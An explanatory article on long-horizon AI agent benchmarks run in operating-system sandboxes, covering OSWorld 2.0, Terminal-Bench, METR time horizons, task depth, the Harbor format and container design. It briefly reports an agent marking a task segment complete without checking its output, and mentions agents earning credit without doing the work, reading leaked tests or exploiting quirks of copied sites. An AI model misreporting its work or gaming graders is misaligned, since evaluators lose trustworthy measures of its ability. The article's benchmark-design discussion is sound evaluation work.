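# Long-Horizon Agent Benchmarks in Operating-System Sandboxes, Deterministic Grading, and the Comparison with Abstract Proxy Tests

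## What is a sandboxed agent benchmark, and what is a proxy test?

A sandboxed agent benchmark is a set of tasks for an AI system to carry out on a working computer, plus a way to inspect the computer afterwards to check whether the system completed them. A proxy test is a short, simple test that costs less to run, and researchers treat its result as evidence of how the system would do on the long, messy task. AI companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers and researchers use them as a guide to the work the model could take over.

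OSWorld 2.0 is a benchmark of 108 computer tasks that XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released in June 2026. Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe one task in which an AI system has to file a user's travel expense claim. The guideline for an old-fashioned reimbursement portal is open on the screen at the start, and the system has to read it for the account codes and upload rules. It then has to find the receipts and e-tickets in an email inbox, the matching charges in a bank account, and the employee details, which the user never supplies, in an earlier expense report. A new email can arrive during the task and change what the claim should contain, so the system has to recheck its earlier entries. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the system has to ask about it before submitting the claim.

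The other test is tiny. A model looks up numbers in a list, one after another, and keeps a running sum.

Sandboxed agent benchmarks and proxy tests both check whether a model can get through many dependent steps without losing track of its progress. They differ in almost every other way, and explaining how requires defining some terms.

### The parts of a test

In the expense claim, the language model works as an agent, meaning it acts on an environment through tools (clicks, keystrokes, commands) and reads each result before acting again. The model itself only takes in text or images and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into a click on the screen, sends back the next screenshot and manages how much of the history the model still receives.

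A turn is one exchange in which the model sends one or more actions and receives the output, so a task can involve more actions than turns. When Yuan and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, send several actions per turn, it averaged 482 actions per task in 103 turns. With one action per turn, it used about 190 of each. It completed 20.6% of the tasks with several actions per turn and 18.5% with one, a difference of about two tasks out of 108, which could be due to chance.

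All this happens inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that the tester can reset to the same starting point for every run. It is usually a virtual machine (a whole computer imitated in software) or a container (a lighter package that shares the core of the host's operating system). An experimental agent could do damage in a real bank account, and real websites change their layout and block bots, so Yuan and colleagues run their own copies of 31 web services, including the bank and the inbox. The running sum needs no sandbox because it contains nothing an agent could damage.

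When the agent stops, a program scores the final state. A deterministic grader is a program that always gives the same score to the same final state. For an expense claim, it can look up the submitted form, compare the amount with the correct one, and check each further condition in the same way. For the running sum, it compares two numbers. It is hard to write code that recognises whether an email suits the occasion, or whether an edited image looks the way the user wanted. For such results, OSWorld 2.0 uses a model judge, a language model that scores the result, in this case against a checklist of yes-or-no items. Model judges supply 11.53% of the benchmark's total score and never more than half of the score on any one task.

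The running sum is an abstract proxy test, a simplified, controlled exercise meant to isolate one ability that long tasks need. It is based on the assumption that if a model loses the total after a few hundred additions, it will also lose track in a long task of which receipts it has already entered.

A statistical proxy is a set of cheap questions used to predict a new model's score on an expensive benchmark. To choose the questions, researchers collect many models' answers to a large pool of them, along with the same models' benchmark scores, and keep the questions on which results rise and fall with those scores. The questions could be about chemistry or geometry even if the benchmark involves expense claims, as long as the predictions hold up.

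How far we can trust these scores depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that people say it measures. The running sum is a reasonable measure of accuracy over many steps but a much weaker measure of office work, because it never requires the agent to ask the user about a doubtful receipt. A realistic test can also measure the wrong ability. An agent could match every receipt to the right charge and still fail the expense claim because it misclicks in a clumsy web form, so its score would be a misleading measure of bookkeeping.

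### History: from WebArena to Terminal-Bench

The benchmarks that set the pattern for sandbox testing date from 2023 to 2025. WebArena, released by Carnegie Mellon University in July 2023, has agents use self-hosted copies of common kinds of website, such as a shop and a discussion forum, and checks what they did. SWE-bench, released by Princeton University in October 2023, gives a model real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The model has to change the project's code, and the grader runs the project's tests to see whether the change works.

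OSWorld extended the idea to the whole desktop in April 2024. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes it as the first controllable environment for benchmarking agents that use a computer. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *OSWorld*, the benchmark has 369 tasks on an Ubuntu Linux desktop. The agent works in ordinary programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and VS Code. The best model in the first round of tests completed about 12% of the tasks. XLANG Lab released a revised version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025. Stanford University and the Laude Institute released Terminal-Bench the same year. Its agents type commands into a text terminal inside a container, with no desktop, to do jobs such as building software or repairing a broken configuration, and test scripts check the outcome.

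Models improved quickly enough to saturate most of these tests. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-reviewed subset of SWE-bench, and at 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The best model in the same table scored 85.4% on OSWorld-Verified. Terminal-Bench has since moved through several new versions. In early December 2026, the benchmark listings on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page showed top scores of 42.7% on Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 71.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, from different systems.

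### Why longer tasks followed

An 85% success rate on the original OSWorld tasks can overstate a desktop agent's ability, because most of the tasks are short. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that only about 12% need more than 20 steps and 5% need more than 50. One task is to fill the background layer of an image with green. A rare long task, at 104 steps, is to grade a set of multiple-choice exams and enter the detailed scores in a spreadsheet.

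Yuan and colleagues put the median time for a person at about two minutes per task on the original OSWorld and about 1.6 hours on OSWorld 2.0, roughly 48 times as long. They argue that a high score on short, self-contained tasks overstates real progress. Their best evidence is that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but completed 20.6% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, at its highest reasoning setting and with batched actions.

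Length is only part of that drop. The new tasks also involve more programs (2.44 on average, against 1.35) and require the agent to find more of the necessary information. The scoring is stricter too, since a task counts as complete only if every one of its checkpoints passes. Tasks have 27 checkpoints on average, each a condition on the final state. With partial credit for the checkpoints that passed, the same runs of Opus 4.8 scored 54.8%. The two headline scores therefore show that short desktop tasks were a poor guide to long ones, but not how much of the difference is due to length.

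Newer systems have raised both figures, and by August 2026 scores on OSWorld-Verified had little room left to improve. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, had an agent system from Intelligence-Indeed in first place at 90.2% that month and Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%. Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists 86.1% for Qwen3.8-Max, as reported by its maker, Alibaba.

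Completion rates on OSWorld 2.0 have risen much further, roughly doubling since June, but the leading agents still leave more than half of the tasks unfinished. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of the tasks, averaged over five runs, with a partial score of 77.9%. In early December, Claude Opus 5 led the leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the benchmark, with 44.33% of tasks completed and a partial score of 77.67%.

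That doubling calls for some caution. Snorkel AI's board has a second row for Claude Opus 5 at the same setting, with 31.43% complete and no explanation of the difference; Steel.dev attributes the lower figure to Snorkel AI's own run. The tasks have also changed. Anthropic tested on an August 2026 release with further repairs to task files and grading scripts, and warned that the results are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Steel.dev records an earlier partial score of 70.6% for Claude Opus 5, also from Anthropic, and the same model got 75.4% on the repaired tasks. A score can therefore rise by almost five points without any change in the model, but a jump from 20.6% to above 40% is too large for repairs of that size to explain.

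The most recent scores are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, from November 2026, reports a score of 89.3% for that model on OSWorld 2.1, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.2%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 81.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 79.5%. These are partial scores on a subset of the tasks called the offline set, and the table gives no completion rates. The 89.3% should not be compared with the 20.6% from June. Fable 5.1 scores 83.5% on this newer set, compared with 77.9% on the August release, where it completed only 41.7% of its tasks. Trackers also differ in which measure they put first. Epoch AI charts completed tasks, while Steel.dev ranks by partial score because it separates the systems better.

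### What realism costs

Researchers keep using abstract tests, even though short tasks may mislead, because broad tests as long and lifelike as the expense claim are harder to control, cost more money to run, and make failures harder to diagnose.

An experimenter can control the length of the running sum by doubling the number of additions and changing nothing else, so if accuracy falls, the extra additions are the cause. The expense claim can't be lengthened this way. A longer version would need more receipts, another application, or a second change of plan by email, and each of those adds its own difficulty along with the length.

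Sandboxed agent benchmarks cost much more to run than proxy tests. Yuan and colleagues estimate about $72 per task for Claude Opus 4.8 in its best configuration, or roughly $7,800 for one pass through the 108 tasks, not counting repeat runs to measure how much the score varies. A running-sum test needs no virtual machines, no copied websites and hardly any grading code.

It is also harder to find out why an agent failed in a sandbox than in a proxy test. A wrong total in the running sum has few possible causes, and a tester can vary the list until only one is left. A failed expense claim could come from a misread receipt, an email that the agent never opened, or a wrong account code. Yuan and colleagues tag each task with the kinds of difficulty it contains, but a low score on tasks with a given tag does not prove that this difficulty caused the failures, because many tasks have several tags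 and an agent may fail before it reaches the hard part. For three models, they had to review the runs and label each one by whether the agent handled the difficulty, the difficulty blocked it, or the run did not test it.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) makes the same criticism of the original OSWorld, where checking only the end state doesn't show whether an agent made a keyboard error or a mouse error, which need different fixes. It splits more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses model judges to decide which ones the agent reached. This recovers some of the missing diagnostic information, but it required more than 67,000 human annotations and relies on a language model for grading.

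Simulations fall between these two kinds of test. AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, puts an agent inside an imaginary company with 47 business applications, including a customer database and the chat program Slack. According to Anthropic, the agent sends requests directly to simulated versions of these applications, and must find out which requests are available, follow layers of company policy, and deal with deliberate distractions. A deterministic grader checks the simulated records, and a single wrong record fails the task. Like the expense claim, the tasks have dependent steps and scattered information, but they involve no screen, mouse or operating system. Even so, the best score in Anthropic's November 2026 table is only 53.9%, from Gemini 4 Carbon.

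Sandboxed benchmarks can also contain simulated parts, which blurs the boundary between them and proxy tests. OSWorld 2.0 runs on a real desktop, but its bank is a replica, and another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, plays the user who answers the agent's question about the inconsistent records. That model is given a fixed set of facts about the task.

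## What makes a task long?

Researchers measure a task's length by the time a skilled person needs, the number of turns a model takes, or the number of operations the task requires and how many of them depend on earlier results. These measures can give very different results for the same task.

The median OSWorld 2.0 task takes a person about 1.6 hours, and *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that 69.6% of the tasks take more than an hour. But a person can also spend 1.6 hours copying and pasting, which is a poor test of whether an agent can keep track of a long job. The benchmark's makers tried to exclude such tasks by accepting only those whose difficulty comes from interdependent steps, though the hours alone can't show how well they succeeded.

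### Human time

In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon, the best-known measure based on human time. An agent's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which METR expects the agent to succeed with a chosen probability, usually 50%.

To find it, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to one very slow attempt. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates. The agent then makes six independent attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure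 on very long ones. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve predicts success from the logarithm of human time. One way to write it is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon (the value of *t* at which the formula gives a 50% chance of success), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task.

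A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task, because factors other than human time affect whether it succeeds. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

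According to METR's newest results, from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In mid-2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gave a doubling time of seven months, possibly shortening to four in 2024.

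Horizons this long are hard to measure, partly because METR has few tasks that take a person days. METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses. Once a model passes nearly every task in the suite, there are also too few failures to locate the point on the curve where its success rate drops to half.

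The November update also added open-ended tasks, which programs can't easily score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes one where models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers had to score the designs themselves, and judged none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks therefore doesn't measure how long a task the same models could handle when success depends on judgement.

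METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimate of any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for error in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. The doubling time could still be wrong if stronger professionals did METR's harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

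The same increase in human time also doesn't always add the same difficulty for a model. METR's curve assumes that going from 3 minutes to 30 adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to five hours, since both are tenfold increases. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. In the refit, difficulty for AI barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and outside that range it rose roughly as METR assumes. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than the next tenfold step will be, though the two steps look the same size on METR's chart.

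The type of work matters even more. METR's 2025 comparison found that horizons grew similarly in other domains but were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because models perceived screens poorly. That helps explain why public models can do some 27-hour software tasks about half the time, yet the leading agents fail to finish more than half of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, where the median task takes 1.6 hours. OSWorld 2.0's strict scoring also accounts for some of this difference. OSWorld 2.0 also found that tasks people find easy are often hard for agents.

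### Turns taken by a model

Counting turns is easier than timing people, because every run produces a count, but the count depends on the model, the settings and how the harness groups actions. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports an average of 318 tool calls per task for Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum thinking, and more than 250 steps per task under the strongest evaluation setting, compared with about 30 in the first OSWorld. These figures support the claim that the new tasks are much longer, but they are not fixed properties of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 took little more than half as many turns on the same benchmark once it could send several actions at a time.

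These counts also come from runs with a generous limit, which puts little pressure on a model to finish in few turns. One model may check each small change before making the next, while another writes a single script. The average number of turns alone therefore can't distinguish a task that requires many turns from a model that tends to use many.

### Work and depth

Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, describe the length of a terminal task with two quantities from parallel computing, work and depth. Work is the number of lines in the shortest sequence of commands, including lines of file content, that would complete the task for someone who already knew everything about the machine. Depth is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read the output of each turn before it can choose the commands for the next.

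Their exact definition of depth is a worst case. An instruction leaves many details open, such as file contents, software versions and default settings. Before it acts, the agent can't tell which of many possible environments it is in. Huang and colleagues consider all the environments that differ only in those details and that the reference solution could solve after some adaptation. Depth is the fewest turns that suffice whichever of them the agent faces:

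*D*\* = min over strategies π of [ max over environments *e* of *n*(π, *e*) ]

A strategy π chooses the next commands based on everything the agent has read so far, and *n*(π, *e*) is the number of turns it needs in environment *e*. The worst case matters because a strategy made for one known environment could send the whole reference solution as a script without looking at anything, which would give nearly every task a depth of one.

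Suppose an agent has to make one edit in each of fifty files, and the instruction lists every file and its new value. The work is about fifty lines. The depth is one, because no edit depends on any other and a single script can make them all. A model that opens the files one by one could still take a hundred turns.

Suppose a server won't start because of five faults, and each fault produces an error only after the agent has fixed the previous one. Even if each fix takes only one line, an agent that can't anticipate the errors needs at least six turns, whether or not it uses scripts. It starts the server and reads the first error in the first turn, then makes one fix and restarts the server in each of the next five.

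Some dependencies add no depth because the agent can script a response to each possible outcome. For example, an agent that suspects a network port is occupied can write a script that tests the port and switches to another if necessary. A step needs its own turn only when the agent can't list the possible outcomes in advance, as with an unfamiliar error message or code that it has to read before patching.

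METR makes a similar distinction. It would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split them up. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems, like the faulty server. But METR has to make this distinction when it chooses tasks, because fifty edits could take a person as long as five hidden faults.

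### Measuring depth with turn limits

Trying every strategy is impossible, so Huang and colleagues estimate depth by limiting the agent's turns. They tell the agent that it has at most 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 turns, advise it to batch its commands, and stop it when it reaches the limit. The estimated depth is the smallest limit under which a run passes. They measure work by counting the lines of the reference solution, excluding blank lines and comments.

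A model that is bad at combining commands would make a shallow task look deep, so the method uses two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and takes the lower estimate. Both models were also tested on whether they could combine commands when told to. One exercise put ten independent steps in a single file. In another, each step needed the previous answer, but the file showed all ten steps from the start, so a script could work through them. Both models passed all 12 runs within three turns, while the older DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed none because it went through the steps one or two turns at a time. In a third exercise, the answer to each step was the key that decrypted the next, and no model could finish six such steps in three turns. The method can therefore distinguish a chain of observations from a list of steps that only looks like one.

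The paper then audits 734 tasks from six existing datasets. Language models generated the tasks in TMax, FACET, SETA and RST. People wrote the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The tasks in TerminalWorld-Verified come from recordings of real terminal sessions, and people reviewed them. The figures below cover only the tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved in at least one of two runs without a turn limit.

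| Dataset | Solved tasks | Median turns without a limit | Median depth | Depth of three or less | Median work (lines) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMax | 94 | 5 | 1 | 100% | 58 |
| FACET | 53 | 7 | 2 | 92% | 204 |
| SETA | 91 | 5 | 1 | 98% | 25 |
| RST | 58 | 7 | 2 | 79% | 119 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37 | 8 | 1 | 89% | 44 |
| TerminalWorld-Verified | 68 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 11 |

Across the four synthetic datasets, 94% of the solved tasks pass within three turns. In TMax and SETA, a model can complete nearly nine in ten without reading any output. TMax reports an average of 16.3 turns per task, which would suggest a fairly long interaction.

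The human-curated tasks are only slightly deeper than the synthetic ones, with 10% having a depth of five or more, compared with 6%. The median depth of the Terminal-Bench 2.0 sample is one. The synthetic tasks contain more work, but mostly in the form of longer scripts, with a median of 68 lines against 17 for the human-curated tasks.

These figures cover only tasks that a model can already solve. The other 333 have no depth estimate, and the model may fail some of them because they are deep. Huang and colleagues also left out tasks that need graphics processors, large downloads or external services. Runs on the existing datasets average only 6 to 13 turns even when unsolved tasks are included, but a failed run can be short even if solving the task would take many turns.

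### Does depth make a task harder?

To test this, Huang and colleagues compared depth with the published pass rates of other models on the two human-curated datasets. They used rank partial correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree after removing the effect of a third. A value of −1 would mean that deeper tasks always had lower pass rates, and 0 would mean no relation.

With work held constant, the correlation between depth and pass rate was −0.31 on the 105 solved tasks and −0.49 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone. Turn count had almost no correlation with pass rate once depth was held constant (+0.06, 95% confidence interval −0.18 to +0.26).

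Depth predicts pass rates, but only modestly. Squaring the correlation of −0.31 gives about 0.1, so depth explains roughly a tenth of the variation in pass-rate ranks that remains after accounting for work. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 it explains about a quarter, but that sample has only 37 tasks. Some of the relation could be circular, because an unlucky failure at a limit that was sufficient for the task raises the depth estimate, and unlucky failures are more common on hard tasks. Such failures should rarely affect the tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed in both unlimited runs, and when the analysis was restricted to those, the correlation on the human-curated tasks strengthened to −0.43.

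Pass rates were clearly lower only for tasks that combined high depth with a large amount of work. Difficulty labels from the models that generated the tasks barely predicted pass rate, with correlations between −0.07 and −0.11, while the ratings that human authors gave Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks reached −0.46.

The depth estimates will probably fall as models improve, because a model that guesses better about the environment needs fewer observations. Adding GLM-5.3-Flash as a second model lowered the estimate on 40 of the 160 existing tasks it attempted. On tasks that pass in a single turn, the model writes about twice as much text under the one-turn limit as without it, because it reasons about the environment instead of looking at it.

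The harness also affects the estimates. This study's harness shows at most 10,000 bytes of output at a time and waits at most 60 seconds for a command, so reading a long log or waiting for a slow installation takes extra turns. On a graphical desktop, an agent often needs a new screenshot before it can choose its next click, which would add turns even to simple work. A depth of 40 in a terminal is therefore not comparable with 40 steps in OSWorld 2.0.

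### Building deeper tasks

Huang and colleagues also generated 105 new tasks, at about a dollar each, with a method meant to produce depth. It is hard to ensure that later stages depend on earlier ones when a model writes a whole task in one pass. Their generating agent instead works inside a container with real software and plans one goal in three to six segments. It writes the instruction for a segment, carries it out, and then writes the reference solution and checks based on what the software did. Each later segment starts from the state the previous one left.

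Every segment contains at least one key step, where the usual method goes wrong in this environment and the agent can discover this only by running it. The instruction states the goal and the results that will be checked, but not the fix. The next segment depends on something that exists only if the agent handled the key step correctly.

In one task, the agent builds and packages a plugin that adds a type of private network connection to Linux. In the third segment, the agent can copy the plugin into the right directory without an error, but the program that loads plugins searches a different directory by default, so the agent has to load the plugin from its full path to confirm that it works. In the fourth segment, the agent packs everything into an archive. The archive unpacks normally elsewhere, but it works only after the agent has changed the file paths recorded inside. The reference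 solution is 162 lines long, and the estimated depth is 40.

Removing a segment's key step from the reference solution made that segment's checks fail in 598 of 604 cases, and the next segment failed in 421 of 500. Most segments therefore depend on the one before, though about one in six can succeed without it. For 35 of the environments, the depth of the task that originally came with the environment could also be measured. Of these original tasks, 26 had a depth of one, while all 35 new tasks had a depth of at least 20, so the software itself isn't the source of the depth.

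Handing out a task in segments forces the agent to take up to six extra turns. To test whether the effect was larger, the segments of 25 tasks were merged into single instructions, and the reported depth did not fall in 17 of them. The model could no longer solve nine of those 17 within the original limit, which shows that the merged versions are difficult but not that they need as many turns. The other eight give clear evidence that merged tasks can still need as many turns.

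DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 54 of the new tasks, with a median depth of 40 and a median of 315 lines of work. Of the six models tested, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate at 47%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 44%, and GLM-5.3-Flash had the lowest at 17%. Sonnet's figure excludes 15 tasks on which it gave no valid result, mostly because a safety filter refused the request. Small differences in reliability per segment compound over six segments, which helps spread out the scores.

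Agents sometimes failed because they treated a deep task as a shallow one. In a task about managing a cluster of servers, GPT-6 Luna had to run five operations in a set order and save their output to a log. It sent all five commands in one turn. The first command paused for confirmation and read the following commands as its input, so the log recorded the operations in the wrong order. GPT-6 Luna marked the segment complete without reading the output.

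## How is a realistic computer environment built for a test?

To turn a job like the expense claim into a test, a builder chooses a workflow, fixes the software, fills the machine with files and records, writes the instruction, runs the agent, and keeps the final state for the grader. Every run has to start from an identical machine, because otherwise a tester can't tell whether the model or the machine caused a change in score.

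### Choosing the workflow

Companies rarely publish a complete piece of office work because it tends to involve private data and in-house tools. Public material is mostly beginner tutorials and questions about single steps. *OSWORLD 2.0* therefore tried four ways of finding tasks, and reports that one of them, using a small group of trained annotators, produced about 90% of the final set.

The annotators learned a field by watching YouTube tutorials, reading documentation and trying the software. They drafted tasks from Reddit discussions, tutorials and their own work experience. A second annotator checked each draft for feasibility, overlap with existing tasks and ambiguous success conditions. Annotators also built the files, environments and graders for the tasks they proposed.

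Interviews with practitioners gave good candidates but cost too much to do in large numbers. Questionnaires were quick to send out, but respondents misjudged how complex a task should be and rarely supplied missing context afterwards. A language model could generate many tasks, but it made up unrealistic input files and combined unrelated operations. Its task designs also did not account for alternative solutions, so an agent could earn credit without doing the work. The makers kept the model only as a source of ideas.

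Most of the tasks therefore reflect an outsider's view of a profession. Someone who learned video editing from tutorials can choose a realistic program and result, but may not know which parts of the job take professionals the most time.

### The Harbor format

Terminal tasks need fewer parts than desktop tasks, and the Harbor format lays those parts out clearly. Harbor is a Python library that began as the software for Terminal-Bench, and Harbor's developers list it as the official harness for Terminal-Bench 2.0. Harbor's *Overview* defines a task as a directory with these contents:

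- an instruction file, which holds the text that the agent receives
- a settings file, with time limits and the amount of memory, storage and processing power
- an environment folder, usually with a Dockerfile, a recipe of commands that builds the container
- a solution folder, with a script that carries out the reference solution
- a tests folder, with a script that inspects the result (Harbor calls this grader a verifier)

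For each run, Harbor starts the container and gives the agent the instruction. When the agent stops, the test script runs and writes a number to a reward file, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Harbor can also run the reference solution in place of a model, and if that solution fails the tests, the task is faulty.

Harbor adds the tests and the reference solution to the container only at run time. Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* explains that builders using the older Terminal-Bench format sometimes copied the tests into the container image by accident, where an agent could read them. The older format also relied on code outside the task to turn test output into a pass or fail. A Harbor task produces its own score, so other software that supports the format can run it.

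Connecting 20 benchmarks to 10 agents one pair at a time could take 200 pieces of code, but a shared format reduces that to 30. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ported more than 80 benchmarks to Harbor this way. Porting can change a benchmark without anyone noticing, so they ran the same agents and models on the original and ported versions and compared the scores.

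### Containers and virtual machines

A container shares the host's kernel (the core of the operating system), while a virtual machine has its own, so a container can't run all the software that a virtual machine can. A Linux container can run a compiler, a database or a web server, but not macOS. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026) lists the main reasons to choose a virtual machine: the software needs a different kernel, an older operating system or special virtual hardware, or the tester wants stronger isolation.

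In *CUA-Lite*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the original OSWorld desktop as a container and kept the tasks, setup and graders unchanged, so the two versions can be compared directly. They measured one copy of each, with the same amount of memory and number of processor cores.

| | Virtual machine | Container |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | 31 GB | 6.8 GB |
| Memory in use | 3.8 GB | 0.6 GB |
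| Start-up time | 29.3 s | 21.3 s |
| Processor use when idle | 5.7% | 1.4% |

The container starts only eight seconds sooner than the virtual machine, but it needs about a sixth of the memory, so a tester can run many more copies at once. It also runs on any host with Docker, the standard container software, while the virtual machine needs hardware support that shared and cloud computers often lack.

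The container also gave scores similar to the virtual machine's. On 332 tasks, the scores of 13 models differed by 2.7 percentage points on average and by 5.0 at most, and the rankings almost matched (a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement). The container can therefore be used to rank models that are far apart. But five points is about 17 tasks, so one model's score from the container shouldn't be compared with another's from the virtual machine.

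A macOS benchmark can't avoid using a virtual machine, so its builders have to reduce the time and storage each reset takes. *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) runs a macOS virtual machine inside a container and uses copy-on-write, in which all copies read from one shared disk image and each records only its own changes in a separate layer. To reset, the system discards that layer. A fresh machine is ready in 30 seconds and takes up about 1 GB. An earlier macOS benchmark, macOSArena, copied a 40 GB disk image for every container and took five minutes to start. Another, macOSWorld, ran on dedicated Macs in the cloud and needed 15 minutes per reset. At that rate, resetting one Mac for each of MacAgentBench's 676 tasks would take about a week.

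Virtual machines are also safer than containers. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* explains that code that breaks out of a container reaches the host's kernel directly, whereas a virtual machine adds a hardware-enforced barrier. The toolkit in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses containers for getting started with agent tests and virtual machines for high-risk ones.

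### What a screen adds

A terminal agent sends text and gets text back, so its sandbox needs little more than a command line and some files. An agent that works through a screen also needs a desktop with windows, applications already open in the right state, and a way to receive screenshots and send clicks and keystrokes. The sandbox has no monitor, so software must imitate one in memory.

A container can supply all this for simple cases. *UI-CUBE* (2025) describes a benchmark that runs an Ubuntu desktop and a browser in each container. One connection carries the screen image and the agent's input, a second lets the grader inspect the web page, and a third delivers the web application the agent has to use. A server with 16 GB of memory can run about 15 of these containers at once. The builders chose containers over virtual machines because containers start faster and more of them fit on one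 server. They considered the weaker isolation sufficient because the tasks involve operating applications, not changing the operating system.

A screen-operated task also has more state to save. If an agent has half filled in a form, the text may exist only in the browser's memory, and a copy of the disk won't include it. Containers often fail to capture the state of windows, browser profiles and desktop services, according to *TClone* (2026), and cloning an entire virtual machine is resource-intensive. The system in *OS-Wizard* (2026) still saves the whole machine, capturing the disk, memory, processor state and device state at the same moment so that it can restore a desktop in the middle of a task.

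The screen can also change while the model is choosing its next action. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an advertisement drifts across a hotel booking site, and the agent has to close it before booking. The agent finds the close button in its screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the click arrives. A slower model or connection lengthens this delay, so the speed of the test equipment affects how hard the task is.

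### Filling the machine

Once the software is installed, the builder adds the files, messages and records that the task needs, such as the receipts and bank charges for the expense claim. For each copied website, an annotator edits the site's data on a management page and exports it as a file, which the setup program loads before every run.

All these records have to describe the same person, so the annotators make sure that names, dates, amounts, past submissions and message histories agree across the sources. An accidental mismatch would spoil the expense claim in particular, because the agent is supposed to find a deliberate inconsistency and ask about it, and it could reasonably ask about the accidental one instead.

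The builder also has to choose between live websites and copies. A live website is as realistic as possible, but its layout changes, it blocks bots, and it keeps any changes earlier agents made to the account. Testers can't reset it, so the website may have caused a failed run, and nobody can repeat the run to check.

OSWorld 2.0 copies only the websites that carry information a task depends on. It reports 31 copies, although its appendix lists 48. Most of the copies have new names (Gmail becomes MailHub and Slack becomes TeamChat), partly so that an agent that closes a tab doesn't go looking for the real Gmail.

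A copy contains only the features that its builders thought to include. An agent familiar with the real Gmail might look for a search option that MailHub lacks, and the copied bank is unlikely to interrupt it with an unexpected security check. The makers also warn that agents may learn to exploit quirks of the copies over time. Some services don't need to be copied, because anyone can install the real software. The benchmark includes the real versions of GitLab, where programmers store and share code, and Moodle, a site for online courses.

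Benchmarks built for live websites can also be run on copies. WebVoyager was designed for 15 live websites, and Zhou and colleagues run it on offline copies of them.

### The instruction, new messages and a simulated user

The instruction states only the goal, and the agent must work out the rest. Instructions in MacAgentBench average 28 words. Fu and colleagues made four versions of each of their 169 original tasks by changing details such as file names and dates and having a language model rephrase the request. The resulting 676 tasks are not independent, since an agent that fails one version will probably fail the others.

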